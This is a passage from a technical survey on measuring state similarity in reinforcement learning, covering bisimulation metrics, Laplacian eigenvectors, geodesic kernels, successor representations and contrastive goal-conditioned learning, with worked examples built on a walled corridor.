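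### Distant states that should share values

States separated by a short trip always have similar values, but states far apart can also have similar values. Suppose there is a mirror image of the corridor next to the original, with its own goal and no passage between the two. The temporal distance between a cell and its mirror image is infinite, yet they have the same value. Merging them would be correct and would let the agent learn the values in both corridors from experience in either.

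*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) gives a related example of a grid with an exact copy of itself above it, where each move has an even chance of taking the agent to the other level. The copy doubles the number of states but adds nothing to the problem, so a good notion of similarity should treat the two versions of each cell as one state.

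Bisimulation compares states by what happens after each action. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent processes, and Givan, Dean and Greig adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2003. Bisimilar states have equal optimal values, but the slightest difference in a probability can make two states non-bisimilar, and probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly.

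Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance. With a common choice of weights, it is

d(s, t) = maxₐ ( |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γW(s, t, a) )

Here W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic task, W is the distance between the two next states. The definition of d is recursive, like the Bellman equation, and repeated substitution starting from d = 0 converges to the solution in the same way.

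This distance limits the difference in optimal values:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof is by induction over rounds of value iteration. For any action, the values of two states can differ because of the immediate rewards, which the first term covers, or because of the next states. If the inequality holds for the next states, their expected values differ by at most W. The inequality therefore holds after every round and in the limit.

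### A worked example

A hall has a far cell, a near cell and an exit on the right. Moving right takes the agent from the far cell to the near cell, and then through the exit. Moving left takes it from the near cell to the far cell or, if it is already in the far cell, leaves it there. The only reward is 1, for going through the exit, which ends the task. At γ = 0.9, the near cell is worth 1 and the far cell 0.9.

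We can compare the near and far cells one action at a time. Moving left from either cell gives no reward and leads to the far cell, so it contributes 0. Moving right gives a reward of 1 from the near cell and 0 from the far cell, a difference of 1. It leads from the near cell to the end state and from the far cell to the near cell, and those two destinations are a distance of 1 apart. The total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

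The metric also has trouble with a mirror-image hall whose exit is on the left, because it compares actions with the same name. Moving right from the cell near the exit leads to the exit in one hall but away from it in the other. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden solved this in 2009 with *lax bisimulation*, which compares each action with the most similar action in the other state. Castro's on-policy bisimulation instead compares only what the agent's policy does in each state, whatever the actions are called.

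| States compared | Difference in optimal value | Bisimulation | Lax bisimulation | On-policy, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near cell and far cell | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.81 | 1.9 |
| Far cell and end state | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Near cell and its mirror image | 0 | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |

Castro proved that the difference between two states' values under a policy is at most their on-policy distance, even if the policy is not optimal. Under the policy that turns into the dead end, the on-policy distance between the seventh and eighth lower cells is 0.282, exactly the difference in their values.

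However, the first row of the table shows a serious weakness. The near and far cells differ in value by only 0.1, but every version puts them far apart because their rewards arrive at different times. In a deterministic task, the on-policy distance adds up the discounted differences between the two sequences of rewards. If the agent collects a single reward of 1 at the corridor's goal, it collects it at different times when starting from cells at different distances, so the two rewards don't cancel. The distance between the cells is then the sum of their values instead of the difference.

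The goal is therefore 1.9 from the next cell in its row but only 1.135 from the lower-left cell, across the wall. The lower-left cell is the nearest neighbour of every other cell because it has the lowest value. An agent that copied the value of the nearest neighbour could assign 0.135 to the cell next to the goal, whose true value is 0.9. The bound still holds, but it allows large errors. An agent that shared values only over short distances would avoid this error, but it would share very little near the goal.

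### Comparing the metrics

Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, tested how well different metrics transfer values between states. They generated 100 random tasks, each with 200 states and 5 actions. In each state, every action had a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1 and led to a random set of states with random probabilities. They computed the optimal values exactly, revealed them for only some of the states, and gave every other state the value of its nearest revealed neighbour. They repeated this 50 times per task and did the same for Q-values.

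The comparison covered six metrics. Two only recorded whether states were bisimilar or lax bisimilar, with a distance of 0 or 1. Two were the corresponding graded metrics. The last two were the largest difference between two states' optimal Q-values over all actions, and the largest such difference over a sample of 50 policies.

| Metric | Copying optimal values | Copying optimal Q-values |
|---|---|---|
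| Bisimilar or not | poor | poor |
| Lax bisimilar or not | poor | poor |
| Bisimulation | worse than lax bisimulation and optimal Q-values | worse than both Q-value metrics |
| Lax bisimulation | best | poor |
| Difference in optimal Q-values | second best | very good |
| Difference in Q-values over 50 policies | worse than lax bisimulation and optimal Q-values | better than bisimulation |

The yes-or-no metrics failed because hardly any two states in a random task are exactly equivalent, so nearly every state ended up in a separate group. Lax bisimulation was best for values but failed for Q-values because it ignores the names of actions. In the mirror-image halls, it correctly gives the two near cells the same value. But it would be wrong to copy one cell's Q-value for moving right to the other cell, since moving right leads to the exit from only one of them.

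In a third test, Le Lan and colleagues grouped the states with each metric and ran value iteration on the groups. The metric based on optimal Q-values did better than the one based on 50 policies, which surprised them because value iteration passes through many policies before it reaches the best one. The result shows what an ideal metric could achieve, but the metric is not a practical method because it requires the solution in advance.

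These tests provide little evidence about barriers, because the random tasks have no geometry and Le Lan and colleagues did not include Euclidean or temporal distance in the comparison. They also studied a four-room grid, which has walls, but they mapped the distances and the resulting groups there without testing how well values transfer.

Computing bisimulation is also slow. Le Lan and colleagues, correcting an earlier estimate by Ferns and colleagues, estimate that the time grows slightly faster than the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the time by more than 32.

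### When rewards change or are rare

Bisimulation distances depend on the reward, so they can become invalid when the task changes. An example from Ferns and colleagues has four states and one action. If no state gives a reward, all four are bisimilar. If one state gives even a tiny reward, it forms a group of its own, and the others are bisimilar only if they have the same chance of reaching it. Adding this reward would not change temporal distance, so an agent can use temporal distance for any new goal in the same environment.

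Sparse rewards cause a related problem during learning. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, point out that an agent that has not yet found a reward has no evidence that any two states differ. The largest possible on-policy distance is

largest difference in reward / (1 − γ)

and this is 0 when all observed rewards are 0. A network trained to match these distances maps every state to the same point. In the corridor, that would merge the two sides of the wall just when the agent needs to find a way round it. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added a reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, and trained the embedding to reveal which action led from one state to the next. They also limited the size of the embedding vectors, which can otherwise grow out of control. Their method coped better with sparse rewards and solved difficult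 control tasks with visual distractions on which earlier methods had failed.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the difference between actual rewards with the difference between random samples from a reward predictor. The predictor is always somewhat uncertain, so its samples differ even where every reward is 0. Liang and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected distances from all shrinking to 0. But noise of equal size everywhere separates neighbouring cells with no wall between them as much as cells on opposite sides of a wall, so the proof does not show that the embedding represents barriers. They use the distance to reward exploration and report better results than recent methods on simulated robot tasks and two-dimensional mazes.

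### Learning behavioural metrics with neural networks

Exact computation is impossible in large tasks, so recent methods train networks to approximate bisimulation or similar *behavioural metrics*, which compare rewards and transitions. Castro trained a network on a 31-cell grid to estimate the distance between two cells from their coordinates. Its estimates came reasonably close to the exact metric, although long training could make them too large. The grid had a penalty of 1 for walking into a wall, so the rewards indicated where the walls were. The network also learned by bootstrapping, using its estimate for each pair's next states as part of the target. A learned metric could therefore have the same leakage it is meant to prevent.

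Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, identify two faults in the standard metric. Its definition of the reward difference is too imprecise to distinguish some situations, and it gives rewards and next states fixed weights even though their importance changes during training. Their version compares state-action pairs and adapts the weights. They prove that it converges and report that it is effective on two sets of simulated robot tasks.

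A larger comparison suggests that the metric may not be the reason these methods work. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested five such methods on 370 combinations of simulated robot tasks and distractions, such as random numbers added to the state or videos playing in the background. They also measured how well each embedding filtered out the distraction, by comparing the distance between two observations of the same underlying state with the distance between two randomly chosen observations.

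SimSR, the best method on tasks without images, also trains its network to predict the next state's embedding, and scales all embeddings to the same length. Luo and colleagues found that the prediction was crucial to SimSR's success. DeepMDP, an older method without a behavioural metric, also predicts the next embedding, along with the reward. On a difficult task with a simulated finger, adding a standard normalisation layer to DeepMDP raised its score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR scored 885 on the same task.

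To isolate the effect of the metric, Luo and colleagues trained separate embeddings that did not influence the agent's behaviour. Embeddings trained only to match a behavioural metric filtered out some of the distraction, but less than embeddings trained only to predict the next embedding. Training on both objectives generally did no better than prediction alone. These experiments measured whether embeddings ignore irrelevant differences between observations. Separating states across a barrier is the opposite task, because the embedding has to enlarge a small difference that matters.

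## Kernels and basis functions built from the transition graph

An agent can measure travel distance from its recorded transitions without training a network, because each transition links two states that are one step apart. Joining these links gives a graph of the task that does not depend on coordinates.

### From transitions to a graph

This map is a graph whose nodes are states. An edge joins two states if the agent has moved from one to the other in one step. The agent never steps through a wall, so no edge crosses one. In the corridor, a single walk from the lower-left cell to the goal produces the whole graph, a chain of 20 nodes.

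A value function that jumps across a wall in space can still be smooth on the graph. One way to measure this is to add up the squared differences in value over all the edges:

Σ (V(i) − V(j))², for every edge between states i and j

For the true values in the corridor, this sum is 0.05. If the graph also had an edge between each pair of cells that face each other across the wall, the sum would be 2.53, about 49 times as large. Almost all the roughness would come from moves the agent cannot make. *Proto-value Functions* (Mahadevan and Maggioni, 2007) therefore argues that an approximator should be smooth on the graph instead of in Euclidean space.

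### Gaussian kernels on shortest paths

The simplest such approximator keeps the usual Gaussian kernel and changes only the distance. Sugiyama, Hachiya and colleagues (2008), in *Geodesic Gaussian kernels for value function approximation*, define

K(s, s′) = exp(−SP(s, s′)² / 2σ²)

where SP(s, s′) is the length of the shortest path between the two states on the graph and σ is the width. A geodesic is a shortest route along a curved surface, and the path on the graph approximates one. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes the lengths quickly because each state has only a few neighbours.

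The corridor's goal and lower-left cell are one unit apart in a straight line but 19 steps apart in the transition graph. With a width of 5, an ordinary Gaussian kernel gives them a similarity of 0.98, and the geodesic kernel gives them 0.0007. The geodesic kernel still gives the two cells at the opening a similarity of 0.98. Narrowing the ordinary kernel enough to separate the goal from the lower-left cell would also separate neighbours in the same row.

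The change also corrects the earlier example, in which a single update leaked through the wall in all four models. With radial basis functions, that update raised the value of the cell across the wall to 0.798. If the basis functions use path length instead, that value stays at 0, while the value of the next cell in the row rises as much as before.

Sugiyama and colleagues used these kernels as features in a linear model of the Q-function. They trained it with least-squares policy iteration, which fits Q-values to recorded transitions, switches to the policy that is greedy for those values, and repeats. To turn a kernel on states into a feature of a state-action pair, they evaluated it at the state the action leads to. They also placed a kernel at every goal. With few kernels, these two choices together gave much better policies than spreading the kernels evenly and ignoring where actions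 lead.

### Tests in mazes and on a robot arm

The main comparison used two mazes with walls. For each run, Sugiyama and colleagues collected 20 random walks of 300 steps and estimated the graph from them. They repeated this 100 times for each maze and method, with kernel widths of 1, 5 and 9. They measured the mean squared error of the values and the share of states from which the agent reached the goal by a shortest route.

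Narrow kernels had very small value errors, whether they used Euclidean or geodesic (path) distance. Geodesic kernels of width 5 or 9 had larger errors, which grew with the number of kernels, but they produced much better policies than any other method. Euclidean kernels, by contrast, did worse as they became wider, because wide ones reach across the walls.

This can happen because a greedy policy depends only on the order of the values at neighbouring states. Halving every value in the corridor would cause large errors but leave the policy unchanged. But the values of the lower-left cell and the cell beside it differ by only 0.015, so raising the lower value by 0.01 and lowering the higher one by 0.01 would send the agent the wrong way. Narrow kernels produce small bumps of this kind. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest that wide geodesic kernels give better policies because their values are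 smoother, but they did not prove it.

The robot-arm test used a simulated arm with two joints, each moving in steps of 5 degrees. The arm had to touch an object without hitting obstacles. The researchers built a graph with 1,605 nodes from 50 series of 1,000 random movements. Over 30 runs, a small number of geodesic kernels gave almost perfect policies, while ordinary kernels never passed 60% success, however many there were. The values from ordinary kernels rose smoothly through the blocked region, so the arm moved straight towards the obstacle and got stuck behind it.

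These mazes and the arm are small and deterministic, so a few random walks recover the graph almost exactly. A harder test used the Khepera, a small wheeled robot whose state consists of eight noisy infrared sensor readings. It was rewarded for moving forward and penalised for collisions. The researchers grouped the readings into 696 nodes and tested the policies in a more complicated simulated environment than the training one. Geodesic kernels again did significantly better than ordinary kernels. When facing a wall, the robot kept backing away and driving forward again under the policy from ordinary kernels, but turned under the policy from geodesic kernels.

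### Proto-value functions

Geodesic kernels require a choice of centres and a width. Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, had already proposed features that come from the graph as a whole. They use the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W

where W(i, j) is 1 if an edge joins states i and j and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many neighbours each state has. Multiplying L by a function f on the states gives, at each state, the sum of the differences between f there and f at the neighbours.

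An eigenvector of L is a function that L only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue equals the sum of its squared differences across the edges, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are smooth. Proto-value functions are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and the agent estimates the value function as a weighted sum of them.

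A corridor with only two columns is small enough to work out in full. Its four cells form a chain from the goal at the upper left, through the two right-hand cells, to the lower left. The Laplacian is

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower right | Lower left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

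and these are its eigenvectors, in order of smoothness:

| | Eigenvalue 0 | Eigenvalue 0.586 | Eigenvalue 2 | Eigenvalue 3.414 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.5 | 0.271 |
| Upper right | 0.5 | 0.271 | −0.5 | −0.653 |
| Lower right | 0.5 | −0.271 | −0.5 | 0.653 |
| Lower left | 0.5 | −0.653 | 0.5 | −0.271 |

The smoothest eigenvector is constant. The next one falls steadily along the route, so the two left-hand cells get its highest and lowest values even though they are adjacent in space. The true values are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The best fit with these two eigenvectors gives 0.991, 0.914, 0.805 and 0.728.

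In the full corridor, the five smoothest of the 20 eigenvectors fit every value to within 0.053 and put all the cells in the right order, so a greedy agent takes the correct route from every cell. With three eigenvectors, the lower-left cell and the cell beside it both get a value of 0.180, so their values don't determine which way the agent should go.

Mahadevan and Maggioni tested the method on a grid with 57 reachable cells, divided into two rooms joined by one door. The second eigenvector was negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, so it separated the rooms without using any reward. About 20 eigenvectors per action were enough for nearly optimal behaviour, averaged over ten runs, and 25 did about as well as a table.

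Polynomials and radial basis functions did considerably worse in the same test, but this is weak evidence about Euclidean distance because both took a cell's index number as input rather than its coordinates. On a grid ten cells wide, the numbers of two vertical neighbours differ by ten, so even within a room, some neighbouring cells had inputs that were far apart.

Sugiyama and colleagues found that Laplacian eigenvectors had the same weakness as narrow kernels. On a maze with 326 nodes, 40 eigenvectors gave a much smaller value error than 40 geodesic kernels, but small fluctuations in the values led to wrong actions. The geodesic kernels gave the optimal policy. Each eigenvector extends over the whole graph, so noise in one place can also reduce accuracy elsewhere.

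### The successor representation

Another way to describe a state is to list where the agent goes next. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that states should share values to the extent that their successors are similar. Dayan's successor representation gives each state s a list with one entry for every state s′. The entry is the expected number of future visits to s′, with later visits discounted:

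M(s, s′) = E( Σₜ γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in s′ at time t, otherwise 0], starting in s )

If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, adding up the visits gives

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. If each state s′ gives a reward R(s′), the value of s is the sum over all states of visits times reward:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If an agent in the corridor walks straight to the goal, its list for the lower-left cell has 1 for the cell itself, 0.9 for the next cell on the route, and so on down to 0.135 for the goal. Only the goal is rewarded, so 0.135 is also the cell's value. The goal's list contains only the goal, so it has almost nothing in common with the lower-left cell's list, while neighbours along the route have similar lists.

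The lists depend on the policy. Under the policy that turns into the dead end from the first seven lower cells, the lists of the seventh and eighth cells have no state in common, although they are one step apart. This is appropriate for that policy's values, but it misrepresents how close the two cells are for an agent still looking for a better policy. The agent also has to relearn the lists whenever the policy changes.

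For a random walk, the successor representation and the Laplacian contain the same information. Suppose the agent in the four-cell corridor moves forward or back with equal probability and stays where it is when it hits an end. Its transition matrix is then P = I − L/2, which has the same eigenvectors as L. So does M, and an eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ has the eigenvalue

1 / (1 − γ(1 − λ/2))

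in M. At γ = 0.9, the four eigenvectors in the table get 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61. To compute values, M multiplies each pattern in the rewards by these numbers, so smooth patterns dominate even if the reward is confined to one cell. This is the reason for keeping the smoothest eigenvectors.

A fixed number of eigenvectors can still be too few. Mahadevan and Maggioni mention a constructed example in which the method does badly because the rewards contain none of the smoothest eigenvectors. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) proves that an error in representing the reward with the first k eigenvectors grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ) in the values.

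Large tasks need features instead of a table with one entry per state. Successor features, for example, reduced leakage in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*.

### False edges

All these methods depend on the graph, and a single false edge can create a path through a wall. If a faulty position reading makes the agent record a step from the lower-left cell to the goal, the shortest path between them falls from 19 steps to one, and their geodesic similarity at width 5 returns to 0.98. Nine of the ten lower cells then have a shorter path to the goal through the wall than around it. Sugiyama and colleagues warn that the graph's topology can change in this way when transitions are very noisy.

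Grouping states can have the same effect. If one node covers floor on both sides of a wall, paths in the graph can cross the wall at that node, even if the agent recorded every transition correctly.

Some methods also create edges between states only because they are close in space. Jakab and Csató (2012), in *Manifold-based non-parametric learning of action-value functions*, join two stored points if exp(−d²) exceeds a threshold, where d is the Euclidean distance between them. In the corridor, neighbours in a row and cells facing each other across the wall are all one unit apart, so exp(−d²) is 0.37 for both. A threshold of 0.3 therefore joins neighbours in a row but also adds edges across the wall along its whole length. Raising the threshold to 0.5 removes every edge from the graph. Mahadevan and Maggioni also join nearest neighbours in their continuous tasks, where an agent rarely visits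 exactly the same state twice.

Weighting each edge by how often the agent makes that move gives some protection against false edges, but only in methods that use the weights. Commute time, the expected number of steps that a random walk takes to get from one state to another and back, does use them. If the false edge in the corridor has one hundredth of the weight of a real one, it reduces the commute time between its two ends by only about 15%, because the walk seldom uses it. (The calculation treats edges as electrical resistors, a standard equivalence.) The shortest-path length between the same two states falls to one step however rare the false edge is, unless rare edges count as longer. Weighting also makes a real door that the agent seldom used look like a long detour.

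### Unvisited states

A graph says nothing about a state that is not in it. For a new state s, Sugiyama and colleagues find the nearest node s̃ in a straight line and add the two distances:

distance from s to a centre c = Euclidean distance from s to s̃ + shortest path from s̃ to c

If the nearest node is on the other side of a wall, the new state gets path lengths measured from the wrong side. This is the same error that Euclidean distance causes, but limited to the gap between nodes. Avoiding it requires the nodes to be closely spaced compared with the thickness of the wall, the same requirement that made averagers need so many grid points.

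Jakab and Csató compared this rule with one that averages the path lengths of all stored nodes, weighted by their Euclidean closeness to the new state. Averaging avoids sudden changes in value between new states, but it also includes nodes from across the barrier. They tested path distance on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance, with a fixed policy and only three training episodes. Path distance gave much smaller errors than Euclidean distance when the model could store few points, but it did worse over a range of larger sizes, and eventually the two were equal.

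### One-way moves

Most of these methods treat every edge as passable in both directions. In the version of the corridor with a one-way ledge, an undirected graph records each drop as a two-way edge. It therefore places the lower-left cell one step from the goal, when the agent needs 19 steps to get there.

Shortest paths can respect direction if the graph does, but the Gaussian formula then gives two different similarities for the same pair of states. Eigenvectors are harder to adapt. The matrix of a directed graph can have complex eigenvalues, so researchers usually make it symmetric first. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, do so with

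L = I − (P + P*)/2

where P* contains the transition probabilities of the same process run backwards in time:

P*(s, s′) = μ(s′) P(s′, s) / μ(s)

As before, μ(s) is the share of time that the agent spends in s. The formula works for any policy that keeps revisiting all the states, and Giorgi and colleagues show that it matches what the usual neural methods estimate. But a drop from the ledge still links the two cells in one direction through P and in the other through P*, so the eigenvectors cannot show which direction was possible.

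### When the kernel is not valid

Some methods also need a kernel to be positive definite. This means that for any states s₁, …, sₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ K(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≥ 0

Ordinary Gaussian kernels always satisfy this condition. Feragen, Lauze and Hauberg (2015) proved in *Geodesic Exponential Kernels* that a Gaussian kernel on shortest-path distance satisfies it at every width only if the space is flat, meaning that every triangle of shortest paths has the same distances as a triangle in Euclidean space.

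The corridor passes, because a chain is equivalent to a straight line. A block of two by two open cells already fails. Its neighbouring cells are one step apart and its diagonal cells two, so at a width of 1 the similarities are 0.607 and 0.135. With the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1 in order round the block, the sum is

4 × (1 − 2 × 0.607 + 0.135) = −0.31

Whether this matters depends on how the agent uses the kernel. Sugiyama and colleagues use kernels only as features in a linear model, and any function can be a feature, so their method is unaffected. Support vector machines, a common classification method, need positive definite kernels. So do Gaussian processes, which estimate a value and its uncertainty and treat the kernel as a covariance. In the block of four cells, a Gaussian process would assign a variance of −0.31 to a combination of four values, but a variance cannot be negative. Jakab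 and Csató use a shortest-path Gaussian kernel in a Gaussian process, so their method can have this problem.

Feragen and colleagues show that the kernel exp(−SP/σ), which uses the plain distance instead of its square, is valid on a wider range of spaces. It is valid at every width on the block of four cells, but it is not valid on every graph, so a designer still has to check.

### Learning the eigenvectors with neural networks

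Computing eigenvectors exactly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. Recent methods therefore train a network φ to output a state's entries in the smoothest eigenvectors. Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, describe the usual training loss, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has two parts. One is the average of

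‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

over recorded transitions from s to s′, which pulls consecutive states together. The other pushes randomly chosen states apart and keeps the outputs independent of one another, since the network could otherwise map every state to the same point.

The network usually receives coordinates as input, so it has to learn a function that jumps at walls, just as a value network does. In the four-cell corridor, it has to output 0.653 for one cell and −0.653 for the cell across the wall. The task is still easier in some ways, because the loss contains no bootstrapped targets that could spread an error, training needs no reward, and the agent can reuse the result for any goal in the same environment.

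Training needs data from the whole state space. Wu and colleagues started their random walks at uniformly chosen states, which a real agent cannot do. When Erraqabi and colleagues instead reset the agent to one fixed state, the data clustered around that state. In three small mazes, a linear critic using the resulting features predicted values much less accurately. Their method trains exploratory skills alongside the embedding, and each helps the other extend to new areas. From a fixed start, it matched the accuracy of the standard loss with uniform starts.

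Newer work has mostly improved the training loss and still uses favourable data. *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition* (2025) tests a new loss on grid mazes, with coordinates as input and a million transitions collected by a random policy from uniformly sampled starting states. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) learns both eigenvectors and eigenvalues with an earlier loss, ALLO, and uses them for planning.

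### Whether distance between eigenvectors tracks travel time

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the distance between two embeddings φ(s) and φ(s′) can put states in the wrong order when it is used to measure how hard it is to get from s to s′. In the corridor, with the two smoothest eigenvectors after the constant one, the distance from the goal is 0.71 for the lower-right cell, which is ten steps away, but only 0.63 for the lower-left cell, which is 19 steps away. Using more eigenvectors does not solve the problem. With all of them, every pair of different states is exactly √2 apart, whatever the graph looks like.

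Wang and colleagues correct this by dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives smooth eigenvectors more weight. With all the eigenvectors, the squared distance between two states is proportional to the commute time between them, and in the corridor it equals the number of steps. With only two eigenvectors, the squared distance is 8.7 for the lower-right cell and 16.1 for the lower-left cell, close to the true values of 10 and 19 steps.

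Commute time describes a random walk, so it differs from temporal distance, which depends on the best route. Adding a second route of the same length halves the squared distance between two states but leaves the length of the shortest path unchanged. Two states in a large open room can therefore seem closer than two in a narrow passage with the same number of steps between them.

In tests on two grid mazes and two continuous ones, the original distance sometimes grew as the agent approached the goal, while the rescaled distance fell steadily. Wang and colleagues then gave agents an extra reward for being close to the goal according to each distance. Agents using the rescaled distance needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the same performance. Ten dimensions were enough for mazes with more than 300 states, and learned eigenvectors worked as well as exact ones. The experiments did not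 test whether the embedding reduces leakage in a value function.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) still uses the unscaled idea. It builds a distance between state-action pairs from a learned Laplacian embedding, on the grounds that embedding consecutive pairs close together roughly captures temporal distance.

Barriers also make the eigenvectors themselves a less efficient basis for values. Giorgi and colleagues proved an upper limit on the value error for tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward per step. With exact eigenvectors, it is proportional to

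1 / √(λ₂ λₖ₊₁)

where λ₂ is the smallest eigenvalue above 0 and λₖ₊₁ belongs to the smoothest eigenvector that the agent leaves out. Graph theorists call λ₂ the algebraic connectivity, and it is small when a few edges hold the graph together. In the corridor, the wall reduces it from 0.098 to 0.025.

The researchers then added between 1 and 50 walls to a 15-by-15 grid, leaving every cell reachable, and kept 20 eigenvectors. The error rose with the number of walls for both exact and learned eigenvectors. Longer routes may explain part of the rise. The agent lost a point for every step that did not reach the goal, so walls, by lengthening the routes, probably made the values vary more. Giorgi and colleagues report absolute errors, which grow with that variation even if the fit is proportionally as good.

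## Neural embeddings trained to reflect travel time

A network can also learn travel time directly, without using the eigenvectors of a random walk. It takes two states as input and estimates how long the agent needs to get from one to the other. The agent can use this estimate as a value function, or use the network's internal vectors as an embedding that determines which states share values.

### Value functions with a goal as input

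A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) takes a goal g as a second input and estimates how readily the agent reaches g from s. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. Without discounting, the best possible value is minus the number of steps on the shortest path, d. With discounting, it is

V*(s, g) = −(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

This value falls steadily as d grows, so it determines the distance:

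d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V*(s, g)) / log γ

In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the value of the lower-left cell for the upper-left goal is −8.65, which gives d = 19.

If the agent instead receives a single reward of 1 on arrival, V*(s, g) is γ^d. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) defines distance as the base-γ logarithm of this V*. In a deterministic task, this is again the length of the shortest path. When outcomes are random, the distance also increases with the risk of failing to reach the goal. In the earlier example of a move that traps the agent one time in ten, the distance at γ = 0.9 is two steps instead of infinite.

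A designer doesn't need to specify a reward to train such a function, because any state the agent reached later in a recording can serve as the goal for the earlier ones. But TD learning can leak value across barriers here, as it can with any other value function. The three methods below avoid bootstrapping. The first two use elapsed time in whole recordings, and the third imposes constraints on the distance.

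### Regression on elapsed steps

The simplest method treats travel time as an ordinary prediction problem. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, define the distance from s to s′ as the expected number of steps that the current policy takes between them, given that it visits both in the same episode. The agent records episodes, picks two moments i and j from one of them, with j no earlier than i, and trains the network to predict the gap. The loss is the average of

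½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²

The agent then picks a goal and trains its policy with −d(s, g) as the reward at every step. It updates the distance using episodes from the new policy. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic task, alternating these two steps to convergence gives a policy that takes the shortest path.

They tested the distance in an S-shaped maze with two coordinates as input. The learned distances to the goal followed the walls and closely resembled the true distances when mapped. Conditions were favourable, since every episode started at a random place in the maze and the policy was training to reach that same goal. On a harder task, a robot hand with nine joints learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees. This took eight hours, and a human operator chose ten times which recorded state to use as the goal.

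In a simulated version of the valve task, Hartikainen and colleagues replaced the regression with a TD update and changed nothing else. The agent then failed whether its input was images or exact states. This fits the earlier evidence that bootstrapping spreads errors, although the valve has no wall and the experiment did not measure errors in the distances.

The definition covers only successful trips, so the learned distance doesn't reflect the risk of failure. Hartikainen and colleagues give an example with two paths to a goal. One takes two steps but succeeds only with probability p, and the other takes three and always succeeds. The learned distance for the risky path is 2 however small p is, so an agent that always moves to the state nearest the goal would choose it. If the agent is instead rewarded with the negative distance at every step, a failed attempt lowers its total reward,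 because the agent stays far from the goal after failing.

The method can also fail at a barrier because its loss contains only pairs from the same episode. The network gets no training signal that two states are far apart unless the agent travelled between them. If every episode in the corridor lasted ten steps, the lower-left cell and the goal would never form a training pair. The network would have to estimate their distance from similar inputs, such as the goal and its neighbour, which are one step apart. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* reduced this problem by labelling pairs from different walks as far apart.

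### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning makes such comparisons its main task. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to distinguish states that the agent reached later in the same trajectory from randomly chosen ones. One network turns a state and action into a vector φ(s, a), another turns a possible future state into a vector ψ(g), and the critic's score is their inner product:

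f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

For each recorded state and action, the agent draws a number of steps from a geometric distribution, in which each further step is less likely by a factor of γ, and takes the state it reached that many steps later as a positive example, g⁺. A future state from a random point in the data serves as the negative example, g⁻. Training maximises the average of

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

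where σ turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. The best possible critic is

f(s, a, g) = log( p(g | s, a) / p(g) )

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that a future state drawn in this way is g, and p(g) is how common g is among future states in general. Eysenbach and colleagues show that p(g | s, a) is a Q-function for reaching g. Since p(g) does not depend on the action, the agent can choose the action with the highest score without knowing p(g).

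The network learns about the wall from the negative examples. When g⁻ lies across the wall from s, the loss lowers the pair's score, even if the agent never travelled between them. However, the critic estimates how likely the policy that collected the data is to reach g, and a better policy might reach it much sooner.

### Quasimetric learning

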